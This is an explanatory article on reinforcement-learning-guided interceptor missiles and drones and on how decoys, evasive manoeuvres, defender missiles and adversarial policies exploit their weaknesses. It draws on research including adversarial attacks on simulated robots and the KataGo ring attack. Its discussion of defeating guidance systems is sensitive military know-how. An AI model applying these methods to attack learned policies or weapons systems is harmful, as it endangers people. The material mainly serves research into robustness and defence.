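# How decoys, evasive targets and defence missiles can defeat interceptors trained by reinforcement learning

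## How interceptors are guided and what a target can do about it

An interceptor is a missile or drone built to hit or catch a moving target, which may be an aircraft, another missile or another drone. In the last seconds of flight it steers by a guidance law, a rule that turns sensor readings into steering commands. Engineers wrote these rules by hand for decades. Since at least 2019, some researchers have instead trained neural networks to steer, using reinforcement learning, which runs a network through a very large number of simulated engagements and strengthens the behaviour that leads to hits. The trained network is called a policy, and an interceptor that steers by one is called a learned interceptor.

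The target's operator can respond to an interceptor in three broad ways: manoeuvre the target, give the interceptor's sensor something else to follow, or send a second vehicle to stop the interceptor before it reaches the target. Each response disturbs a different part of the interceptor's steering.

### The geometry of an engagement

The line of sight is the straight line from the interceptor to the target. Whether the two meet depends largely on the closing speed, which is how fast this line gets shorter, and the rotation rate, which is how fast it turns. The miss distance is the length of the line at its shortest.

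If the line from the interceptor to the target shortens without turning, the two will collide. The target's motion relative to the interceptor has a part along the line and a part across it, and only the part across can turn the line. If the line isn't turning, all the relative motion is along it, so the distance shrinks to zero. Sailors use the same test, because a ship that comes nearer on a constant bearing will hit theirs unless one of the ships changes course.

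The rotation rate, combined with distance and closing speed, also gives the size of the coming miss. Suppose a drone is 500 m from its target and closing at 100 m/s, while the line of sight turns at 0.02 radians (a little over one degree) per second. The sideways speed is distance times rotation rate, or 10 m/s. Five seconds remain, so if neither changes course, the drone will miss by about 50 m. At a distance of 100 m, the same rotation rate would mean a miss of only 2 m.

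Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd (2010), in *Basic Principles of Homing Guidance*, also split errors in the target's expected position into two parts. An error along the line of sight only changes when the two meet, while an error across it causes a miss unless the interceptor steers to correct it. Such errors are normal because another source, such as ground radar, usually guides the interceptor near the target before its own seeker (the onboard sensor that tracks the target) takes over. van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, put the error of a typical ground-radar fix at a few hundred metres, while the final approach needs accuracy on the order of a metre. Their study and most others on learned interceptors deal with this final approach.

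An interception rate is the share of engagements that end in a hit. It means little without the definition of a hit, which varies a good deal between studies. Van Hamersveld and colleagues count any approach within 3 m, assuming the drone would carry an explosive charge. Gaudet (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets*, simulates a missile that must strike the target's body and counts only miss distances under 0.25 m as hits.

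### Pure pursuit and proportional navigation

The simplest guidance law is pure pursuit, in which the interceptor always heads for the target's current position. Against a crossing target the line of sight keeps turning, so the interceptor has to keep turning too. It tends to end up chasing the target from behind, where it can catch the target only if it is faster.

Proportional navigation aims at the collision course instead. It steers in proportion to how fast the line of sight is turning, and in the same direction:

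acceleration = N × closing speed × rotation rate of the line of sight

N is a plain number that the designer chooses. For the drone above, with N = 3, the command is 3 × 100 × 0.02 = 6 m/s², about 0.6 times the acceleration of gravity. The interceptor does not need to predict where the target is going. It accelerates sideways until the line stops turning, which puts it on a collision course.

Palumbo and colleagues show that N must be greater than 2 for the line of sight to turn more slowly as the interceptor approaches. A given sideways speed turns the line faster at shorter distances, so the steering has to reduce that speed faster than the distance shrinks. If the closing speed stays constant and the target flies straight, their equations make the rotation rate proportional to the distance to the power N − 2, so with N = 3 it falls in proportion to the distance. At 250 m, the drone's line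 of sight turns at 0.01 radians per second and the command has dropped to 3 m/s². Both reach zero at the hit.

If the target accelerates steadily to one side, the interceptor's command no longer declines in this way. Under the same equations, it climbs towards N/(N − 2) times the target's acceleration. For N = 3 that is a factor of three, so a target accelerating at 4 m/s² can require nearly 12 m/s² from the interceptor. An interceptor under proportional navigation therefore needs to be able to accelerate comfortably harder than its target, and a study's results depend heavily on how much of this advantage it grants the interceptor.

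The law has lasted because it is simple and needs little information about the target. Palumbo and colleagues call it reliable and robust after fifty years of use, and note that it is the optimal way to minimise the miss distance under certain simplifying assumptions. Its derivation assumes that the missile responds instantly and perfectly to every command, which no real missile does.

### Reinforcement learning, with a target to catch

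In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) trained one quadrotor to catch another in a net. At each step the policy receives observations: the drone's own velocity and orientation, the other drone's relative position and velocity, and the distances to the arena's walls and floor. It outputs an action, here a total thrust and a rate of rotation about each axis. The simulator then moves both drones forward a hundredth of a second and returns a reward, a number that rises with a catch and falls with a crash. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this repeating cycle the agent–environment loop and treats it as central to the field.

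An episode is one run of the loop, from the starting positions to a catch, a crash or the time limit. An untrained policy flies at random. After each batch of episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which led to more reward than expected become more likely. Training takes a great many episodes, but simulated ones run quickly. Gavin and colleagues ran about two billion steps, roughly 230 days of simulated flying, in an hour and 35 minutes on one computer.

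Training maximises expected reward, which is the average reward over the engagements the simulator generates, known as the training distribution. In *Integrated and Adaptive Guidance and Control for Endoatmospheric Missiles via Reinforcement Meta-Learning* (Gaudet and Furfaro, 2021), the simulator chose one of three types of evasive manoeuvre at random for each episode, with a random strength, and drew speeds, distances and angles from fixed ranges. A policy can do very well on average over the training distribution but badly in one part of it, and training gives no direct assurance about engagements outside it. A real opponent looks for the engagements that the policy handles badly. A policy's exploitability is how much worse it does against its best-adapted opponent than optimal play would.

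Gavin and colleagues trained the target as a second policy, which learned to escape while the interceptor learned to catch it. Van Hamersveld and colleagues started with close, slow targets and planned ten stages of increasing difficulty, moving to the next once the policy hit 75% of the time. The policy was still below 75% in the eighth stage when the computing budget ran out.

The interceptor does not observe the target's intentions or much else that would help it choose its actions. Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the current state contains everything needed to choose well. When the agent sees only part of the state, the problem is called partially observable. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, says that such a problem can in principle be solved by computing a probability for every possible true state, given everything seen so far, and acting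 on those probabilities. It calls the exact computation wildly intractable.

So designers give the policy some memory, and training determines how the policy uses it. Van Hamersveld and colleagues feed in a short history of recent observations and the tracker's measure of its uncertainty, because a camera loses sight of the target for stretches. Gaudet and Furfaro use a recurrent network, whose internal state carries over from step to step. Its weights stay fixed in flight, but its internal state evolves differently against a weaving target than against one flying straight, and the steering changes with it. They call this reinforcement meta-learning because training covers a range of environments and rewards a policy that adapts quickly to the one it is in.

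### Randomising the simulator

A simulator is always somewhat wrong about the real aircraft, and a policy trained in only one simulator tends to rely on that simulator's errors. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulated physics and noise between episodes so that the policy has to work across a range of conditions, ideally including those of the real aircraft.

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured the effect of randomising physical parameters in training on racing drones, with no opponent. They trained policies with each parameter varied by 0, 10, 20 or 30% and flew them through a course of gates for 12 seconds at a time. On the smaller of their two drones, the policy trained without randomisation passed 46 gates in simulation but only five to seven in real flight. With 10% randomisation, it passed 46 in simulation and 38 or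 39 in real flight. With 30%, the gap narrowed further, to 41 in simulation and 37 in real flight, but the drone flew more slowly. They also trained one policy to fly both drones, which differ widely in thrust and handling, and it passed 31 gates on the real course.

*MonoRace* (2026), an account of a champion-level racing drone, describes choosing the amount of randomisation as a trade-off between robustness and speed. Randomisation is not strictly necessary. Gavin and colleagues relied on a detailed simulator instead of varying the drone's physics in training, and then flew real drones indoors.

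For an interceptor, the more important limit is that randomising the simulator's physics covers uncertainty about the interceptor's own airframe, but not about how a real adversary will behave. An adversary can choose its manoeuvres to cause a miss, while wind and motor constants vary without any such intent. Adding 30% more variation in drag does not prepare a policy for a manoeuvre that nobody put in the simulator.

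### What a learned policy replaces

A conventional interceptor is guided by a chain of components. The seeker measures the direction to the target. A tracking filter smooths the noisy measurements into an estimate of the target's position and motion. The guidance law turns that estimate into a commanded acceleration, and the flight control system, or autopilot, adjusts the fins or motors until the vehicle achieves it. In a "learned interceptor", a learned policy may replace almost any part of this chain.

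Designs differ in how much of the interceptor's guidance and control is learned. *Reinforcement Learning for Target Jerk Estimation in Interceptor Homing Phase* (Gaudet, Durant and Furfaro, 2026) uses a policy only to estimate how the target's acceleration is changing, and passes the estimate to an otherwise standard filter. *Reinforcement Learning for Angle-Only Intercept Guidance of Maneuvering Targets* (Gaudet, Furfaro and Linares, 2019) replaces only the guidance law, for an interceptor above the atmosphere that steers with thrusters. Other groups have replaced guidance and flight control together.

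| Study | What the policy produces | What stays conventional or outside the study |
|---|---|---|
| Gaudet and colleagues, 2026 | Estimate of the target's changing acceleration | Tracking filter, guidance law |
| Gaudet, 2026 | Fin commands, or adjustments to a standard autopilot | Proportional navigation |
| Gaudet and colleagues, 2019 | Thruster commands | Control of the missile's attitude, telling decoys from threats |
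| Gavin and colleagues, 2026 | Thrust and rotation rates | Motor-level control, detection and tracking of the target |
| Gaudet and Furfaro, 2021 | Fin movements | Processing of the seeker's signal |
| Van Hamersveld and colleagues, 2026 | Throttle and control surfaces | Visual detector, tracking filter |

Researchers expect gains from learned policies for several reasons, though not every reason applies to every row. The classical chain treats guidance and flight control as separate problems, which works as long as the autopilot settles much faster than the guidance commands change. Gaudet and Furfaro point out that this may fail at the very end of an engagement, when the geometry changes fastest. A single policy that does both jobs doesn't rely on that separation. A policy can also be trained directly on the outcome that matters, with limits such as the sensor's field of view included,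 whereas proportional navigation uses only the rotation of the line from interceptor to target. Classical laws tend to assume fairly simple target motion, which is why Gavin and colleagues expect them to struggle against an agile evader, a target that manoeuvres to avoid being hit. Optimal-control methods could handle more complex motion, but they need accurate models of both vehicles and may be too slow to compute in flight.

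In Gaudet's simulations, a conventional autopilot, a conventional one with learned adjustments and a fully learned one performed about equally under ideal conditions. The two learned versions performed better when the aerodynamic model was wrong, when the nose cone bent the incoming radar signal, or when the target manoeuvred. Gaudet and Furfaro report that their policy beat proportional navigation by a large margin, but that result calls for more caution because the policy flew in a full three-dimensional simulation, while the benchmark ran in a simplified model restricted to one plane.

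Gaudet, who replaced guidance and control together in 2021, kept proportional navigation in the 2026 flight-control study. One advantage of such partial designs, according to Gaudet and colleagues, is that leaving the standard filter equations in place makes the system simpler to certify for flight.

### Three countermeasures

A target can **manoeuvre** to exploit limits in the interceptor's prediction and agility. Prediction relies on a tracking filter, which forecasts where the target should be, compares the forecast with the next measurement, and corrects its estimate by an amount that depends on how uncertain it calculates the forecast to be. The forecast assumes a type of motion, such as nearly constant acceleration. When the target breaks that assumption, as Gaudet and colleagues explain, the filter underestimates the uncertainty of its forecast. It then gives new measurements too little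 weight, and its estimate can drift away from the target altogether.

Engineers' standard defence is to run several filters at once, each with a different assumption about how the target will move, and blend their estimates according to how well each fits the measurements. This helps, but designers can include only a handful of the continuum of manoeuvres available to a target. Each added filter also takes more computing time and reduces the influence of the others. A learned policy with memory in effect makes the same kind of forecast, and it has a similar weakness because it learned how targets behave from those in its simulator.

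A cruder tactic is to exploit the interceptor's limited agility. Even with perfect information about the target's motion, the interceptor may be unable to turn hard enough in the time left. Studies differ widely in the agility advantage they assume for the interceptor. Gaudet gives it a nominal 20 g against the target's 4 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity. Gaudet and Furfaro trained with an advantage of five to one and tested down to two to one, and the 2019 study by Gaudet and colleagues used two to one throughout. Gavin and colleagues gave both drones identical abilities, reasoning that a single pursuer cannot catch a faster evader. A hit rate measured at five to one is a poor guide to the hit rate when the two are equally agile.

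**A decoy** is an object or signal meant to be tracked in place of the target. It misleads the interceptor's seeker, while the steering still works as designed. Proportional navigation stops the rotation of the line of sight to whatever the seeker is following, so if that is a decoy, the interceptor flies a collision course to the decoy. A policy that takes its observations from the same seeker has the same problem. Some deceptive signals corrupt one measurement instead of presenting a whole false target. Gaudet and colleagues mention radar deception that falsifies the range, and suggest that a policy using only angles should be immune to it. That seems right, but such a policy can still follow a false object. They also state that a missile must tell threats from decoys on its own, but they leave that task out of their simulation.

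**A defender** is a missile or vehicle launched to stop the interceptor before it reaches the target. The interceptor then has to avoid being hit while it tries to hit the target, and these aims conflict. A good collision course is nearly straight, which makes the interceptor easy to predict, but swerving takes it off that course. One second of sideways acceleration at 10 m/s² leaves the interceptor with 10 m/s of sideways speed, the same error as in the drone example above. With five seconds to go, that produces a 50 m miss unless the interceptor uses more effort to steer back.

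Proportional navigation has no term for a defender. A reinforcement learning policy could in principle learn to trade off reaching the target against avoiding the defender, but only if it observes the defender and has trained against defenders that behave something like the real one.

### Recognition is not guidance

Most news about "AI interceptors" is about recognition software, which finds the target in a camera image. The policies described here are for guidance, meaning they steer the interceptor once the target is found.

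Most of the examples come from the war in Ukraine. Varenikova's *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia* reports that the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall trained the AI in its interceptor drones on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions. Dozens of companies use the same kind of footage to teach their systems to recognise attacking drones. Humans still handle crucial parts of the engagement. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes drone AI as software that compares camera images with stored examples and then adjusts the motors or control surfaces to fly at the match. That last step is guidance, but it doesn't require a learned policy, since plain pursuit would also fit his description.

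The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from 2025, lists image recognition, target locking, homing and terminal guidance as distinct tasks for machine learning. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the think tank CSIS in the same year, also treats target recognition and autonomous navigation separately. It says recognition software can recognise targets despite decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but that the models need a constant supply of new battlefield data as the other side changes its methods.

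Recognition systems are trained on recorded images and improve as more are collected. Guidance trained by reinforcement learning needs a simulator that responds to the policy's actions, because a recording cannot show what would have happened if the interceptor had manoeuvred differently.

Van Hamersveld and colleagues combine a trained visual detector and a learned steering policy in one aircraft. The detector draws a box around the target in each camera frame, a conventional filter uses the boxes to estimate relative position and speed, and the policy steers from that estimate. When they tried to train the policy on the raw boxes, it never learned to intercept. For comparison, they also tested proportional navigation and pure pursuit with the same detector and filter, so that any difference in simulated results would come from the steering. A decoy that the detector mistook for the target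 would mislead all three steering methods.

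## What game theory and adversarial training say about beating a learned opponent

An evader's best manoeuvre and an interceptor's best steering each depend on what the other will do. Game theory, the mathematics of such situations, predicts that a policy that does well against familiar opponents can fail badly against one who has studied it. Researchers have produced such failures in simulated robots and in the strongest programs for the board game Go, though nearly always with better access to the policy than a wartime opponent would have.

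### Pursuit and evasion as a game

Rufus Isaacs developed the theory of differential games at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s. *Differential Games II* (Isaacs, 1954) examines the definition of a differential game, in which the players steer continuously and equations of motion determine where their choices take them. In the standard example, a pursuer tries to capture an evader that tries to escape. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia, 2020) uses the time until capture as the payoff, while some of the work it surveys uses miss distance. For an interceptor in its last seconds of flight, the probability of a hit is a natural payoff.

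A strategy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation. Write J(p, e) for the probability of a hit when the interceptor uses strategy p and the evader uses strategy e. A saddle point is a pair of strategies, p* and e*, such that for every alternative p and e

J(p, e*) ≤ J(p*, e*) ≤ J(p*, e)

The left half means that the interceptor cannot gain by abandoning p*, and the right half means that the evader cannot gain by abandoning e*. The number in the middle is the value of the game. An interceptor that plays p* will hit at least that often, whatever the evader does, but another strategy might hit a clumsy evader more often.

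Isaacs's best-known example is the homicidal chauffeur, in which a fast car with a wide turning circle tries to run over a slow pedestrian who can turn on the spot. For given speeds and turning circles, the solution gives the starting positions from which the driver can guarantee a hit and those from which the pedestrian can guarantee escape. Weintraub and colleagues say the problem represented military applications in a form that researchers could publish. They also cover games with more players, including ones in which the target has a defender.

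The guarantee needs several assumptions, and real engagements strain all of them:

- Both vehicles must move as the equations say, within known limits.
- Each side must know the full state of the game at every moment. Isaacs called games with restricted information "the most vital area for future research".
- The two sides' aims must be exactly opposed, although a real evader may also care about fuel or about reaching its own destination.
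- Somebody must be able to compute the saddle point. Weintraub and colleagues recount a NASA study from the field's early years which found that such solutions gave pilots useful information, but did not endorse them for automatic control.

Their survey also notes that if one player's control law is already fixed, the other player faces an ordinary optimisation problem in which the fixed opponent is part of the environment. An interceptor whose learned policy does not change after training puts its opponent in this position.

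### Why optimal play may be random

If both sides see everything as it happens, a fixed rule can be optimal, because the pursuer can respond to each turn as it happens. This may not hold when one side has to act on old information. In *The Problem of Aiming and Evasion* (1955), Isaacs studied a bomber attacking a ship, where the bomb takes time to fall and the bomber must aim at a predicted position. He noted that any fixed plan for the ship is disastrous once the bomber knows it, and that any fixed aiming rule lets the ship escape every time once the ship knows it. Both sides therefore need mixed strategies, which specify probabilities instead of definite moves.

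Isaacs simplified the problem by putting the ship on a row of points and having it jump one point left or right at each tick. If the bomb takes one tick to fall, the ship can only be in one of two places when it lands, and it should toss a coin every time to choose between them. The bomber then hits with probability 1/2. If the ship went left 60% of the time, the bomber could hit 60% of the time by always aiming left.

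When the bomb takes two ticks to fall, the problem becomes surprisingly hard. The ship can end up two points left, two points right, or back where it started. If all three were always equally likely, the bomber could do no better than 1/3. Isaacs showed that the ship cannot keep the odds equal, because being as unpredictable as possible now makes it more predictable later. After certain sequences of jumps, equal odds would force the ship to jump in one particular direction, and a bomber that waits for such a moment can hit at least half the time.

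The ship's best compromise is to reverse direction with probability x at each jump and otherwise carry on. Two jumps later it is two points further along with probability (1 − x)², back at its starting point with probability x, and two points the other way with probability x(1 − x). The bomber will aim at the most likely of these positions. Setting the first two probabilities equal gives x = 0.382, which makes the largest probability as small as this rule allows. Ferguson's *On Discrete Evasion Games with a Two-Move Information Lag* gives a proof that no other kind of evasion does better, because the bomber can get arbitrarily close to a 38.2% hit rate whatever the ship does. For a three-tick fall, Ferguson could only show that the hit rate under best play by both sides lies between 0.284 and 0.294, and he mentions a conjecture that no strategy with a limited memory is optimal for the ship.

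A homing interceptor has an advantage over a falling bomb because it keeps correcting its course until the end. It still lags behind a turning target, because its tracking filter and airframe take time to react. *Efficient Communication for Pursuit-Evasion Games with Asymmetric Information (2023)* studies a pursuer that depends on a remote sensor for information. When the sensor reports continuously, the evader's equilibrium steering is a fixed function of the current state. When the sensor reports only a limited number of times, the evader may have an incentive to depart from that steering, and may do so at random.

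### The left–right game

A game small enough to solve by hand shows what this means for training. An interceptor and an evader each choose left or right at the same time. Using illustrative numbers, the interceptor hits 90% of the time if the choices match and 20% if they differ.

If the interceptor goes right with probability q, its hit rate is 0.2 + 0.7q against an evader that always goes right and 0.9 − 0.7q against one that always goes left. Raising q increases the first rate and lowers the second, so the interceptor's guaranteed hit rate is highest when the two are equal. They are equal at q = 1/2, where both are 55%. The evader can also hold any interceptor to 55% by choosing left or right with equal probability, so 55% is the value of the game.

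Now train the interceptor in a simulator whose evaders go right 80% of the time. Its average hit rate there is

0.8 × (0.2 + 0.7q) + 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.7q) = 0.34 + 0.42q

This increases with q over its whole range, so training produces a policy that always goes right and hits 76% of the time. Against an evader that always goes left, the same policy hits 20% of the time. Its exploitability, the gap between the value of the game (55%) and its hit rate against the best-adapted opponent (20%), is 35 percentage points.

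| How often the interceptor goes right | Hit rate in training | Hit rate against its worst evader | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 55% | 0 points |
| 80% | 67.6% | 34% | 21 points |
| 100% | 76% | 20% | 35 points |

The ranking by training score is the reverse of the ranking by robustness. The training algorithm worked correctly, since always going right is the best reply to those evaders. More simulated engagements, a larger network or a better optimiser would only produce the same policy faster.

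In a realistic engagement, nobody knows the value of the game, so exploitability can't be computed exactly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that exact calculation works for some small games but not for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Researchers can instead train an opponent, known as an adversarial policy, specifically to make one fixed policy fail, and measure how badly that policy does. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent may exist. A successful attack therefore proves that the policy has a weakness, but the policy may still have one if the attack fails.

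### Opponents trained against a frozen policy

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) reported the experiment that established this line of research. The victims were policies that another group had trained for contests between two simulated robots: a penalty shootout, sumo wrestling, and You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. That group had used self-play, in which policies train against each other so that each adapts to the other. Training lasted between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps, with opponents drawn at random from older versions.

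Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. The opponent could not see inside the victim's network or tamper with its observations. It could only move its own body and see what happened. The researchers argued that freezing the victim was realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop changing it.

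In You Shall Not Pass, the attacking blocker won 86% of the time, against 47% for a normal blocker. It never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. Strangeness alone doesn't explain this, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time. (In the penalty shootout, random and limp goalkeepers or kickers did win 30% to 50%, so some of those victims were simply fragile.)

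To find out how the attacking blocker was winning, the researchers replaced the runner's observations of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. Against a normal blocker, this masking hurt the runner, and the blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%. Against the attacking blocker, the masked runner won 99% of the time, which shows that the attack depended on what the runner saw.

Attacks were less successful when the rules or the attacker's body limited what it could do. A sumo wrestler loses by falling, so attackers learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its contests while trying to tackle the kneeling opponent, but the attacks on two others won only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than normal opponents did. The attack did much worse in a version with four-legged robots, where the opponent's joint positions took up 15 numbers in the victim's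 observations instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are more vulnerable when the opponent controls more of what they observe. That is plausible, but four-legged robots are also harder to topple, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

Retraining the runner did not protect it against new attacks. Gleave and colleagues first continued training it against the attacking blocker, which cut that blocker's win rate to around 10%, but the runner forgot how to beat a normal one. Training against both kinds of opponent preserved most of the runner's old skill, although normal blockers now beat it 57% of the time, up from 48%. They then repeated the attack on the retrained runners, and the new attackers won at least as often as the original. The new attackers also lay on the ground, but won by tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging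 because the attackers had been forced to use physical contact instead of confusion.

### Stronger attackers and more realistic ones

A different kind of attack alters the victim's observations directly. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) looked for the most damaging attack possible with full access to the policy and small, limited changes to each observation. Many earlier methods picked the most damaging change at each step separately. The paper shows that this can miss the strongest attack, which may do little damage at first while steering the victim into a trap later. In their method, one component learns which direction to push the victim's behaviour, and another calculates the change to the observation that pushes it that way.

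This attack tests the interceptor more harshly than any manoeuvring target could, because a target cannot directly change the inputs to the interceptor's network. Radar deception comes somewhat closer, but it can't produce arbitrary small changes either. The attack is more useful to a developer, who has the policy and wants a pessimistic estimate of its robustness.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) restricts the attacker to behaviour that would be a best response to some opponent, which rules out behaviour that makes sense only as sabotage. The restriction would suit interception, since an evader usually has a mission of its own and gains little by ruining it. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends adversarial policies to settings with more than two parties. It also examines attacks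 that take over one member of a cooperating team. In its experiments, making that member act at random was enough to raise the failure rate sharply, so a team's failure does not show that the attacker did anything clever.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a given policy does badly and keeps a varied collection of them, instead of training an attacker. This is faster than training an attacker and makes no assumption about how the policy's network works. For testing an interceptor, a varied collection of bad situations could be more informative than a single opponent that has found one way to beat it.

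### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked were not especially good at their games, so a much stronger policy might not have such gaps. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learned by self-play and can also search ahead before each move. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it considers.

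Wang and colleagues' first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. When they gave KataGo a hand-written rule against premature passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

So the researchers trained another attacker, using 14% of the computation spent on training KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search, and 95.7% of games against it at 4,096 visits per move, a setting the researchers judge much stronger than the best human players. Even at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the unpatched KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker induces KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo typically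 put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture, so its estimate gave no warning.

The attacker plays Go so badly that most amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Skill at Go, at least as KataGo has it, therefore can't be ranked on a single scale where a higher player always beats a lower one.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions containing the ring. The attacker's win rate fell to zero against a later version with modest search. After the attacker trained further against that version, it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move, with a slightly different ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences: more training on such positions, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence,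 and replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which is less tied to local patterns. They trained new attackers against each resulting system.

| Defended program | Attacker's win rate | Program's search per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on ring positions | 56% | 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 visits |
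| The same program, against a separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 visits |
| Program with a vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 visits |

The defences helped. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games once the nine-round program had 4,096 visits, and attacks in general took more computation than they had on the undefended KataGo. But all the attackers in the table used some form of ring, and human players find the differences subtle and no harder to defend against. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick that worked in 91% of games against a December 2023 version at 512 visits. Their most useful finding for practice is probably that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, while the attacks in their nine-round procedure took 18 times as much computation as the defences.

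According to KataGo's training site, the project switched to transformer networks for self-play in late August 2026, and it describes them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. The 2024 experiment gives some reason to doubt that changing the architecture alone removes the weakness, although the transformer tested then was much weaker than these and had not been trained on ring positions.

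Human players have also narrowed the gap with KataGo through study and ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, after months of studying the program. Some analysts had thought he might need six stones. In the deciding game he avoided complicated fighting and concentrated on territory. By contrast, in an experiment in Wang and colleagues' paper, one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack by reading the attacker's games. He then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot while giving it a nine-stone head start, which would normally guarantee the bot's victory.

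### Why self-play forgets and cycles

Self-play doesn't necessarily prevent this, even though each side spends its whole training looking for the other's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, which nobody can exploit. The left–right game shows how self-play on large neural networks differs from those idealised versions.

In a simple example, an interceptor always goes right. The evader trains against it and learns to go left, and the hit rate drops to 20%. The interceptor then trains against the new evader and learns to go left too, which raises the hit rate to 90%. The evader switches to the right, the interceptor follows, and both are back where they started. Each step improves a policy against its current opponent, but neither policy gets closer to choosing sides at random with equal odds. The hit rate measured right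 after the interceptor trains would be 90% every time.

Cycling depends on forgetting. When the interceptor learns to go left, nothing in its training rewards it for still stopping an evader that goes right. Gleave and colleagues' runner similarly lost its skill against normal blockers once its training no longer included them. But players don't always forget. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, both the attackers and the defenders could generally still beat their opponents from earlier rounds, and the defender's training data was large enough to include games from all of them.

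Go programs seem to suffer more from narrow experience. Wang and colleagues argue that self-play tends to fix the weaknesses that are easy to find, leaving only the hard ones. An opponent that plays like KataGo has no reason to build towards a ring capture, because the plan is bad against any player who can see it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing only an equally strong copy of itself discourages a program from exploring and leaves it with a flawed way of judging ring-shaped groups. After testing another architecture, they consider self-play a likely remaining cause, but they haven't proved it.

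The ring attack is evidence against some researchers' hope that cycles would matter less at high levels of play, where better players beat worse ones more reliably. When KataGo's developers rate a network, they pit it against a variety of others "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", a milder form of the same problem.

### Training against a population

Population training keeps many past opponents and trains against a mixture of them. One version, policy-space response oracles, gives each side a pool of policies. The algorithm works out how each side should mix its pool against the other's, trains a new policy to do as well as possible against the opponent's mixture, adds it to the pool and repeats. Old opponents stay in the mixture while they are still dangerous, so a new policy can't do well if it forgets how to beat them. Wang and colleagues call this approach, along with the league of opponents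 used to train the StarCraft program AlphaStar, a promising alternative to plain self-play, though they accept that it takes more computation. Gleave and colleagues had already proposed a variant that keeps adding new agents to the pool and trains each against a fixed opponent for a long time. Drone researchers have since measured gains from population training in pursuit tasks.

In the left–right game, the pool of evaders would soon contain one that always goes left and one that always goes right, mixed half and half. Every interceptor hits 55% of the time against this mixture, so training neither rewards nor penalises an interceptor that always goes right. The interceptor becomes safe only if its side also keeps two policies and picks one at random for each engagement, so that the evader cannot know which it faces. A developer who trains against a varied population and then deploys only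 the best policy could lose this protection, unless that policy randomises its own choices.

Population training is also limited by the opponents in its pool. Tseng and colleagues used a simple, related method in Go, with nine rounds in which every attacker used a ring. The resulting defender could beat nearly all of those attackers but still lost 81% of its games, at low search, to a new one. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might solve the problem in Go, and that the main obstacle is the time it takes to find each new attack.

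### What carries over to interception

A deployed interceptor policy is usually fixed, like the victims in these experiments, so an opponent who knows it well enough can optimise against it while it stays the same. The same is true of proportional navigation, a fixed rule that anyone can look up. But engineers have had decades to analyse where proportional navigation fails, and its equation shows fairly directly how it will respond to a given turn. A network's failures can stay hidden for years. KataGo appeared in 2019 and many professionals used it, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did.

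Physical limits on a target's motion give an interceptor some protection that KataGo lacks, since a Go player may put a stone on almost any empty point. An evading drone that can accelerate sideways at 10 m/s² can move at most 5 m off its predicted path in one second and 20 m in two, and the motion the interceptor observes has to stay within those limits. If the interceptor observes only relative position and velocity, the opponent controls few numbers, which by Gleave and colleagues' reasoning leaves less room to confuse it. An interceptor that steers from camera images gives the opponent more inputs to manipulate.

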